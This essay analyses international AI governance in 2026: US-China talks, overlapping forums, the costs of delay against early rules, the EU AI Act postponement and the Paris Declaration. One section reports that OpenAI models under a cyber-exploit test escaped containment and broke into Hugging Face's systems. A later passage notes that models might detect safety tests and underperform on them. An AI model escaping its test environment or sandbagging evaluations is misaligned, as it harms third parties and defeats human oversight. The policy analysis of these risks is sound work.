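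If China and the United States agreed on a rule, other countries might well join it. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They opened it to all states, and about a hundred more signed within months. France and China refused, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the next year. The three original countries had left underground tests out of the ban and went on conducting them. A Chinese-American rule on AI could spread just as quickly, but it would probably also cover only what the two countries were willing to give up.

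### Why Trump rejects global rules but not joint ones

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

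Trump has given two main reasons for rejecting global regulation. The first is that it would stifle growth and destroy the technology's potential. How convincing this is depends on the rule, since a duty to report accidents is far less of a burden than a licensing system. The second, which he had used for some time against regulation in general, is that it would slow American companies down and help China overtake them. This is a fair objection to rules that bind only Americans but a weaker one to rules that bind China equally, which may be why Trump can reject global regulation and still propose guardrails with Xi. A deal between two countries also gives the other 191 UN members no vote on what American companies may do.

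American policy could change. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and at least one of their representatives, Yassamin Ansari, wants to pause the development of advanced AI. But a new majority in Congress cannot make the president negotiate, and a domestic ban on AI development would not by itself create an international rule.

### When several forums help and when they hurt

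Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy a regime complex. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argued that a regime complex can be more flexible than one comprehensive treaty, because states can move ahead where they agree and adjust as they learn. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) considered the same choice for AI in *Fragmentation and the Future*. They expected a central body to save effort and carry more political weight, but warned that it could also be slow and brittle, and that locking in an inadequate structure might be worse than fragmentation.

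Much of the current division of labour is sensible. Pax Silica deals with supply chains, the Network with testing methods and WAICO, at least officially, with development. If one body did all three, China and the United States would have to agree on chip exports before it could discuss testing methods.

Several forums can also try different solutions to the same problem. Suppose one group requires companies to report every AI incident within three days, while another gives them a month but asks for a full investigation. After two years, governments could compare the reports and see which system had revealed more. This works only if both groups count the same events as incidents and someone makes the comparison. So far, governments have tried many approaches but learned little from them. The UN Scientific Panel found little evidence about which governance instruments work.

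A company can sometimes obey two different rules at once. If one group requires a report within three days and the other within a month, the company can satisfy both by reporting within three days. But if one group makes developers give their test logs to all its members' regulators and the other forbids sending such logs abroad, no company can obey both. Rules on security and data are the most likely to clash in this way. The experts in July also thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

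A trade dispute shows what happens when two forums have different rules on one subject. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU was blocking genetically modified crops. The EU pointed to the Cartagena Protocol, a UN biosafety treaty that allows more precaution than WTO rules. In 2006 the WTO's panel decided that it did not have to take the protocol into account, since the complaining countries had not joined it. The EU lost most of the case. Both sets of rules remained in force, and countries that belonged to both still had to work out how to reconcile them.

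Governments can also choose whichever forum suits them. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger protection for patents and copyright. Developing countries had a lot of influence in the UN's intellectual property agency, so the rich countries moved the subject to the world trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return. The resulting 1994 agreement bound far more countries to strict rules than the UN agency had. Benvenisti and Downs argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that fragmentation favours powerful states because they can leave a forum and expect others to follow.

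The United States already does some of this on AI. It leads Pax Silica, stays in the Network, attends the summits and sends only working-level officials to the UN Dialogue. Bolivia could not get the same results by changing forums, but a weaker state can still choose the least demanding one. A government that wants to appear responsible without testing anything could join a group that requires only an annual statement, making it harder for critics at home to complain that it was doing nothing.

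Attending every forum also takes a lot of staff. In June and July 2026, governments could send people to the Pax Silica summit in Washington, three UN meetings in Geneva that overlapped in the same week, the World AI Conference in Shanghai and a week of APEC meetings. A ministry with three AI specialists would have had to miss some of these meetings.

Rival groups still borrow from each other. The experts said in July that the International AI Safety Report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law. A shared scientific report can therefore give two blocs a common vocabulary even if they never join the same organisation.

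### The objection from those left out

The Network has one African member and none from Latin America. No African state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, and no state from either region has signed the San Francisco Declaration. If later rules build on these texts, billions of people will live under standards their governments did not help write.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two ways an institution can be legitimate. People may accept its decisions because they had a say in them, or because the decisions solve their problems. Early leaders on AI usually rely on the second, claiming that safer models benefit everyone, including countries that had no say. This argument is reasonable for a global accident, which would also affect countries that didn't write the rules. It is much weaker where interests differ, such as over who gets chips or which languages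 a safety test covers.

Governments also disagree with other groups about which problem is most urgent. In the written consultations before the first UN Dialogue, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Early leaders who focus on safety therefore have the support of most other groups, but not of the governments whose agreement they will eventually need.

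The ranking does not show that governments of poorer countries think safety is unimportant. A ministry without computers or engineers cannot test a model however worried it is, so it may see capacity as the first step towards safety. The five focus areas of the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) include both building AI capabilities and minimising risks. The other groups may not speak for people whose governments lack influence, because the companies, academics and campaigners with the time to write to the UN may come mostly from richer countries.

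The usual defense of small groups is that they act faster, and there is some evidence for this. The Bletchley summit led to a second summit and a set of company promises in under seven months, much less time than the UN took to set up its Dialogue. If a danger is close, delay also harms countries outside the group.

But having few members does not guarantee speed. The United States and China, a group of only two, still had no incident channel in operation almost eight weeks after agreeing to set one up. The Bletchley summit was quick partly because Britain chose a narrow subject and asked for no binding duties. Speed can justify starting with a small group, but it does not necessarily justify keeping the same membership five years later.

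Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that a global institution should do better than any realistic alternative, keep to its own procedures and goals, and give outsiders enough information to challenge it, but need not be fully democratic. A small group could meet this standard. The Network's published guidance comes fairly close on openness, while a private understanding between two presidents, which their officials describe differently, falls far short.

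### Four ways to widen a small group

The simplest option is open accession, which lets any state join if it accepts the existing rules. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime shows the reach and limits of this approach. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in 2001, after drafting it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Other states could join later by invitation, and the convention now has about 80 parties. India stayed out, partly because it had no role in the drafting. Russia objected to a provision on access to data across borders and promoted a new treaty at the UN. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiating one, and it adopted the treaty in 2024.

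The Budapest Convention's founders therefore ended up with a rival treaty. Giving outsiders a larger role might not have prevented this, since Russia would probably have objected anyway. Yet the UN treaty takes many of its offences and investigative powers from the Budapest Convention, so the convention influenced even states that had refused to join it. A group writing AI rules could improve on this by publishing its drafts for comment and setting a date to revise the rules, with a full vote for newer members. The risk is that those members would use the vote to weaken the rules, which is also the argument for admitting members gradually.

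Regional seats give outsiders influence earlier. The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol on ozone has a committee of 14, with seven members from developing countries and seven from the rest. If the committee has to vote, a decision needs a majority in both halves. Members represent wider groups of countries, so the committee stays small. The two-track plan for the AI summits suggests a core group of 16 members, with none from Africa or Latin America. Adding two from each region would bring the group to 20, about the size of the G20 and still small enough to negotiate.

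One seat can't represent a continent perfectly. The African Union, a permanent member of the G20 since 2023, has 55 member states, which would have to agree on a position before each meeting. Kenya, which has its own safety institute, may want different things from a country with no AI companies or regulators. Rotating the seats would spread the experience, but each new member would need time to learn the subject.

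A seat also matters only if the body makes the relevant decisions. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo as well as executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. This work is valuable, but membership gives those leaders no say in how frontier models are tested.

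Shared capacity to test AI systems would give the countries left out something to contribute. The organisation set up under the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations and gives its member states the data and its own analysis. A country with no seismologists available can still learn whether a distant explosion was probably nuclear. The treaty has never taken effect because several states that must ratify it have not, but the monitoring works.

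The safety institutes could copy this with a pool of computers and tools shared by all members. Running the tests need not cost much. In the Network's third joint exercise, two models acting as agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, or 1,404 runs per model. At an assumed cost of $2 per run, an institute could repeat the whole exercise for about $5,600. Skilled staff would cost far more, and a pool could not provide access to models that developers keep to themselves. But it would let Kenya's institute check the Swahili results itself instead of relying on another country's findings. It would also give developing countries an alternative to the evaluation tools that a Chinese state academy is now inviting everyone to pool.

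Money to help countries participate is easy to provide but also easy to waste. In 2003 two UN agencies set up a trust fund to help poorer countries take part in the Codex Alimentarius, the body that writes international food standards. At first the fund mainly paid for officials to attend meetings. Its successor, which began in 2016, concentrates on building expertise within those countries, because an official who arrives without data or technical support has little influence on a standard. An AI fund should likewise pay for a few specialists over several years, with some travel, before it pays for large delegations.

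Shared testing and long-term funding look like the best first steps. Neither changes anyone's voting rights, so they would hardly slow a small group down. They also respond to the governments that ranked capacity first. Regional seats would do more for fairness but would require existing members to give up some control.

Early leaders could also offer capacity in exchange for safety commitments. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. But such help can be misused. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Computing credits, test tools and training carry less risk than the weights of a frontier model, which a government cannot take back after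 sharing them.

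## What does delay cost, and what does acting too early cost?

Giving more governments a say and collecting evidence before writing a rule both take time. Whether the wait is worth it depends on what happens to the technology meanwhile. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow".

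In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the effects on social life. Decades later the problems were obvious, but so much else depended on cars that change had become hard.

Leaded petrol, another of the car's unforeseen problems, fits this account less well. It went on sale in the United States in 1923. After several refinery workers died of lead poisoning the next year, some scientists warned that exhaust fumes would endanger the public. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban but called for further studies. The government did not follow this up properly, and for about 40 years most of the research came from scientists paid by the industry. So the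 evidence came late partly because hardly anyone independent was collecting it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Late control sometimes works. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on the UCLA Law Review's website, points out that rich countries greatly reduced many kinds of pollution long after the technologies behind them had spread. This was possible because the chemistry was familiar even when the machines were new, and because most of the damage was neither sudden nor irreversible. The article also counts nuclear power and aviation as successes, but for a different reason: a few competent organisations built several layers of protection into complex systems. It considers risks harder to manage when they work in unfamiliar ways, depend on how people respond to the technology, or come from broad and poorly defined capabilities. Frontier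 AI seems to have all three features, although only a few organisations build it, as with nuclear power.

### The evidence dilemma

The current version of Collingridge's problem is the "evidence dilemma". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI emphasises the danger of waiting, because conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use.

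Governments may also learn less by waiting on AI than they did by waiting on cars. Developers can replace a model before a careful study of its effects is published. They also control much of the evidence. Some disclosures are compulsory, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A government could therefore wait two years and still know little about the models on the market.

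The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests responses including harder tests in realistic settings, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. All of these need money, and some need access to models, so governments would have to act early to get the evidence they need for later decisions.

### How much changes between meetings

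By the UN panel's figure, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, so it can grow substantially between meetings. It would grow between about 3.3-fold and eightfold in a year, but the summits are no longer annual. Over the 16 months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, it would grow between nearly fivefold and 16-fold. The UN Global Dialogue first met more than 21 months after governments agreed to create it, enough time for growth of between about eightfold and 40-fold.

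The best-known measurement of this kind is METR's "time horizon". METR gives AI systems tasks, mainly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every four months or slightly more from 2023 onwards. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of programming tasks AI agents complete reliably at least tripled in a year, which implies a doubling time of at most about seven and a half months.

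These measurements have serious limits. Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most jobs, and test tasks are tidier than real work. In May 2026 METR said its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which the best systems had already reached. Exam scores are capped at 100%. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the panel, so it can't rise by the same factor again.

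These numbers don't measure danger either. A system that can work on a task for eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as likely to cause an accident. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Even so, a rule tied to a particular level of ability, or to a particular test of it, could easily be out of date by the next summit.

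Treaties move even more slowly than summits. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) note in *Global AI governance* that states have historically been slow to ratify Council of Europe conventions. The cybercrime convention took more than two and a half years to come into force. Soft law is faster to adopt but not necessarily faster to carry out. Roberts and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 had worked with the organisation on its proposed policy tools.

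### What governments lose by waiting

The most obvious cost of delay is the harm that a rule would have prevented in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues find it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, although they lack systematic data on how often. The UN panel links severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that reinforce whatever their users believe. The cost of delaying a rule depends on how much of such harm it would prevent. If a type of fraud costs its victims €100 million a year and a rule would prevent a fifth of it, postponing the rule by 16 months costs them about €27 million.

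Governments also lose bargaining power as companies and other states invest. The UCLA article describes how, once a technology is in use, economic and political interests become committed to keeping it. A finished data centre, for example, has many more employees and lenders to defend it than a planned one. AI developers have already announced hundreds of billions of dollars of such investment. According to UN News (2026), the UN Secretary-General warned at the launch of the panel's report that governments and the public will lose influence over the outcome as AI develops further without common rules. Governments with no models or computing power to bargain with will probably lose the most influence. But delay can help a government if it uses the time to build a good testing institute, or if safer methods become cheaper.

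Rival rules can become fixed too. In the 1850s the Australian colonies of New South Wales and Victoria opened railways with different gauges. Their lines met at the border in 1883, and passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains there until 1962. Choosing one gauge before anyone laid the track would have cost very little. AI rules are easier to change than railways, but companies build software and train staff around each reporting form. The UN panel already finds that some countries' AI laws contradict one another. Tanner and colleagues report that New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. This was probably much easier than it would have been after several years of separate reporting.

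The remaining harm from delay comes all at once, when something goes wrong and officials have no working way to tell one another. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October, six months after the explosion. That is extremely fast for a treaty, so fear can greatly speed up diplomacy, but the convention came too late to help the people who lived downwind of Chernobyl.

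### The Hugging Face intrusion

A much less harmful incident tested AI's incident channels in July 2026. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure whether its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, could turn existing software flaws into working attacks. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

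Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on its blog on 16 July and said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out. A few days later OpenAI announced on its own blog that the agents were running on its models (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive publicly asked OpenAI for complete records so that independent researchers could investigate (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, almost six weeks after the first disclosure. It attributed the breach to a systemic failure of alignment and security (Otto, 2026, *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*).

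Members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down autonomous systems. That ability might help stop the next intrusion, but it wouldn't help the victim identify whose system was responsible. Hugging Face needed a contact who could ask every frontier developer the same day whether it was running cyberattack tests.

Existing law might not have filled the gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to report four types of critical safety incident. One is losing control of a frontier model, but only if this causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injuries from this intrusion. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. That might have applied, but its conditions leave a lot of room for argument.

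Aviation regulators track failures that kill nobody, because they show where a fatal one could start. An AI reporting rule with the same purpose would cover every escape of a model from its test environment, whether or not it hurts anyone. The rule would also need to work across borders, but the incident channel that the American and Chinese governments announced in September was still not operating in mid-November.

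### When the early rule is the mistake

Cars also offer an example of a rule made too early. In 1865 the British Parliament limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead of them with a red flag. Legislators were thinking of heavy steam engines. Parliament later dropped the flag but kept the speed limits and the person on foot until 1896, so the law also covered the first petrol cars. Historians disagree about how much this held back British carmakers, but few people, if any, think the rule suited those cars.

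Thresholds can become obsolete much faster. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using 37 billion parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, so the total computing used in training is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

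The EU prepared for this problem by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new law and designate models that fall below it. The threshold may still have been a mistake, but officials can correct it fairly easily.

An early rule often burdens small firms most because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A duty that costs every developer €500,000 a year would take 5% of revenue from a company that earns €10 million, but only 0.001% from one that earns €50 billion. The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the EU's data protection law had led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that launches of new apps fell by about half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, so their disappearance may not have been entirely harmful. California limited the burden on small firms by applying SB 53's heavier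 duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, assessing borrowers and running some medical devices. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. It said the technical standards, guidance and other tools companies needed to comply were late, and many member states had been slow to designate the authorities and testing bodies that would check compliance. It argued that starting on time would make compliance more costly than legislators had intended.

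The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It delayed most of the duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products by a year, to August 2028. According to Tanner and colleagues, the first of the European standards was approved only that summer.

The stated reasons for the delay are fairly convincing. Without standards, a company making recruitment software would have had to guess what counted as adequate testing, and in a country that had not yet appointed a regulator, it would have had no regulator to ask. But companies that had prepared on time spent money that their less diligent competitors saved. The next time the EU sets a deadline, more companies may wait to see whether it holds. The same problem arose with the EU's law against importing goods linked to deforestation, which the EU postponed in 2024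 and again in 2025, even though some large food companies, including Nestlé and Ferrero, had urged it to keep to the timetable.

The Commission had first suggested starting the high-risk duties only after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. This would have addressed the original mistake of setting a date before the standards were written. The deadlines were important because Roberts and colleagues note that strict standards are generally not in companies' commercial interests. Without deadlines, companies that help write the standards would have a reason to work slowly, since the duties could not start until the standards were ready.

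The EU kept to its timetable for some of the Act's lighter duties. The transparency rules took effect on 2 August, as Tanner and colleagues note. However, the postponement probably also delayed useful reports of serious incidents. The UN panel lists such reports from providers of high-risk systems among its responses to the evidence dilemma. If no system officially counts as high-risk until December 2027, no provider will owe one before then.

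### Comparing the two costs

An invented example shows how to weigh waiting too long against acting too early. If governments wait, there is a 2% chance of an accident that costs 1,000 units, so the expected cost of waiting is 20. Acting now would prevent the accident, but there is a 50% chance that the rule is wrong and costs 30 to correct, so the expected cost of acting is 15. In this example, governments should act now because the expected cost is lower.

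Now suppose companies and regulators come to depend on the early rule, so that correcting it costs 100. This dependence, called lock-in, raises the expected cost of acting to 50. Waiting is now much better, although the danger has not changed. With a 50% chance of error, acting is better than waiting only if a correction costs less than 40.

Governments could also require reporting and testing for a year before writing the rule. Assume that the reporting and testing cost 3, that a quarter of the accident risk falls within that year, and that the evidence reduces the chance of a wrong rule from 50% to 10%. If correcting a wrong rule costs 100, the expected cost is 3 for the evidence, 5 for the year's accident risk and 10 for a possible correction, or 18 in total.

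| Choice | Expected cost if correction costs 30 | Expected cost if correction costs 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 20 | 20 |
| Make the rule now | 15 | 50 |
| Collect evidence for a year, then make the rule | 11 | 18 |

Collecting evidence first has the lowest expected cost in both columns, but this depends on the model's assumptions. If reports and tests provided no useful information, the chance of a wrong rule would stay at 50%, and the bottom row would show 23 and 58. The model also assumes that the rule would prevent the accident entirely. A rule made now that only halved the risk would leave an expected accident cost of 10, bringing the total to 25 even with cheap correction, which is worse than waiting.

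Collingridge would have objected to comparing the expected costs of delay and of acting too early, because he thought people deciding about a new technology don't know the probabilities needed to calculate them. He advised them to choose options that would let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. Croy replies that being able to correct mistakes also costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes are. He thinks people can usually make rough predictions, which improve with experience.

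Both are partly right about AI. Nobody knows whether the chance of a serious accident is 0.2%, 2% or 10%, and the decision to act early or wait depends heavily on which it is. At 10%, waiting has an expected cost of 100, and governments should act even if correcting the rule later is expensive. Governments have more control over the cost of correction than over the chance of an accident, because that cost depends partly on how they write the rule. They can reduce it without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

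### Which steps to take early

The best early steps are cheap to correct and produce evidence for later ones.

| Step | If it turns out to be wrong | What governments learn from it | When to take it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency contacts | Update the list | Who is affected, and how quickly | Now |
| Incident reporting | Change the definition or deadline | How often systems fail, and how | Now |
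| Testing before release | Replace the tests | What models can do | Now, without a permanent pass mark |
| Review dates | Change the date | Whether a rule works | With every new rule |
| Fixed ability thresholds | Cheap if a regulator can change them, slow if only legislators can | Little | After a period of testing |
| Detailed technical requirements | Companies may have to redesign products again | Little | Once a safeguard has proved effective |
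| Licensing | Dismantle an agency and upset companies that hold licences | Which companies are building what | When evidence of severe risk justifies the cost |

Even the early steps can go wrong. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, far more than investigators could examine closely. An AI reporting rule with a vague definition could have the same result. But if an agency received too many reports in the first year, it could use them to identify which kinds were useless and narrow the definition.

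Governments can easily correct testing requirements as long as they don't commit to one test. A rule could require developers to give a safety institute access to a model before release and let the institute choose the tests. The institute could then replace a test that had become too easy without asking legislators to change the law. Setting a fixed pass mark is riskier because scores depend so much on the testers' effort.

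A review clause can make almost any rule easier to correct, but it matters whether the rule expires or continues if legislators do nothing. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents did not have to win a vote to repeal it. If a rule instead continues by default, a bad one may survive. Automatic expiry suits a burdensome requirement with weak evidence behind it. For a reporting duty that imposes little burden, it is probably better to let the rule continue and require a public review every two years.

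Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's other remedies have attracted less attention than his dilemma. One was to keep several technical options open so that nobody depends on a single one. Governments can do something similar by letting two institutes test the same model in different ways before either method becomes a standard. This costs more at first, and the results are harder to compare, so it makes most sense for new kinds of test, where nobody yet knows which method is best.

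Some harms are so severe that governments can't wait for them to happen before deciding what to do, but they can agree on a response now and apply it only if certain evidence appears. For example, they could agree that a developer must delay a model's release if two institutes independently find that it gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. Companies whose models don't give such help would pay only for the tests. The agreement would be much easier to negotiate before anyone knew which company it would affect. However, it would fail if a model detected the tests and underperformed on them, so governments would still need incident reports to discover what the tests had missed.

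## What can a small coalition do without the United States and China?

On 9 November 2026 a small group of governments agreed to work on some of these early steps, including shared tests and incident reporting, without waiting for the United States and China. President Emmanuel Macron had convened about 50 people in Paris and by video, including heads of government, researchers and AI executives. They produced the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which the French presidency calls the Paris Call. The US Treasury Secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but neither country signed. Macron still claimed to have secured commitments "from everyone", as quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

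### Who signed

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the fullest list of signatories. Nine governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed. Four are American (Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI), and the others are Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are not on the list. Neither are Germany and the EU, although Black Forest Labs is German.

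Other accounts give different numbers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day of the meeting, lists six governments, ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil-society signatories, including LawZero, a nonprofit led by Yoshua Bengio. It notes that the list is still changing. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain appear only on the Dutch list, which omits Sakana AI and the civil-society groups without explanation.

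Libnanews (2026) reported seven participating companies. That is probably the number that attended, since the French presidency said executives of seven companies took part. Other companies could have signed without sending anyone. The declaration remains open to new signatories, but no government seems to have published a longer list by early December.

### What they promised

The first of the declaration's three commitments is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories focus particularly on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could also hold testing tools. They expect the Network to help make results comparable. But the Network's July guidance leaves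 out most of the risks the signatories emphasize, so they will need new methods for those.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known limitations and risks, and to support independent evaluation. They also promise mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. This is one of the most concrete clauses in the text, but it covers only operations within a developer's control, and a company can't switch off an open model that someone else has downloaded. The clause also doesn't say when developers would shut a model down, whereas the Seoul commitments did include such a condition.

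Another clause under this heading commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. This may require nothing new of OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States, which has no binding national safety standard for frontier models. However, the clause does not specify whose authorities count. If the nine governments all recognised the same testing standard, they could argue that the companies had already promised to follow it. If the companies disputed that reading, they would have to do so in public.

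The third commitment is to share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems. Governments also promise confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A worker at a San Francisco company could use a British channel, but British law would not stop the company from firing them. California's SB 53 already protects some of these workers.

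The table sorts the main clauses from firmest to weakest.

| Wording | Who would act | Subject | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "commit" | Developers | Shutdown mechanisms | Only operations within their control |
| "commit" | Governments | Channels for whistleblowers | Protection depends on local law |
| "agree" | All signatories | Publishing test findings; a public repository | Each signatory can decide what is sensitive |
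| "commit" | Developers | Independent evaluation | "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices" |
| "committed to working on" | Developers | Clear internal governance with independent oversight | No result is due |
| "recognize" | Governments | Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | No promise to legislate |
| "recognize" | All signatories | A common classification of incidents | No promise to adopt one |
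| "acknowledge" | Developers | Removal of a model's safeguards by others | No specific action |
| "exploring whether" | All signatories | A cooperation mechanism for incidents | Both its existence and its scope are undecided |

According to the French presidency, as reported by ABC Color, governments committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, but in the declaration they only recognise the need to do so.

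The declaration has no timetable, secretariat or penalties. It doesn't define a frontier model or specify who will run the repository. The Dutch version lists "verification" among the subjects that need urgent results, but the Canadian version doesn't, so someone may have added it late. Neither version provides a way to check whether a signatory has kept its promises. Unlike the Bletchley participants, the Paris signatories did not say when they would meet again.

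### The earlier Call for Control

The Paris signatories cite the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" among the work they are building on. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on 21 September 2026, during the annual UN meetings in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) initially listed 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

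The UN Secretary-General welcomed the idea of an institution (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). But the Call is not binding and specifies no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

Only five of the Call's 20 countries are on the Dutch list for Paris: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. In Paris, mandatory testing became evaluation "where appropriate", and the international institution became a question about whether some mechanism would help. The text was weaker even though the argument for starting small would have predicted a stricter one from nine governments than from 20. This is probably because the Call's signatories were partly asking others to act, whereas OpenAI,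 Anthropic and Microsoft had to sign the Paris text themselves. In return for the weaker wording, the coalition gained those companies, as well as Britain, France and Japan.

Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, criticised Britain's refusal to sign the Call, saying it should have joined its natural allies. He thought Britain refused partly because it had special access to American models through the AI Security Institute, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. If he was right, this caution gained Britain very little, because the institute lost some of that access the same month.

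### What leverage the nine governments have

The nine countries produce around 14% of world output, roughly half as much as the United States. Suppose a developer earns 14% of its revenue there, relies on one major model a year and loses all sales during any delay. A test that delayed the model worldwide by two weeks would cost the developer about 4% of annual revenue, so it would accept the delay rather than lose the nine markets. A three-month delay would cost about 25%, so it would leave those markets instead. The developer could also release the model elsewhere first, which would satisfy the nine governments' rules but would not protect their citizens from a cyberattack launched with the model from another country. France, Finland and the Netherlands also have limited freedom to set separate rules, because the EU's AI Act covers much of the subject.

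Governments that have been asking for access to a model will find it harder to threaten to exclude it. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful model (Newsday, 2026). At the G7 summit in Évian a few days later, Macron looked for ways to deploy such models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The Paris Declaration cites the Évian meeting as part of its groundwork.

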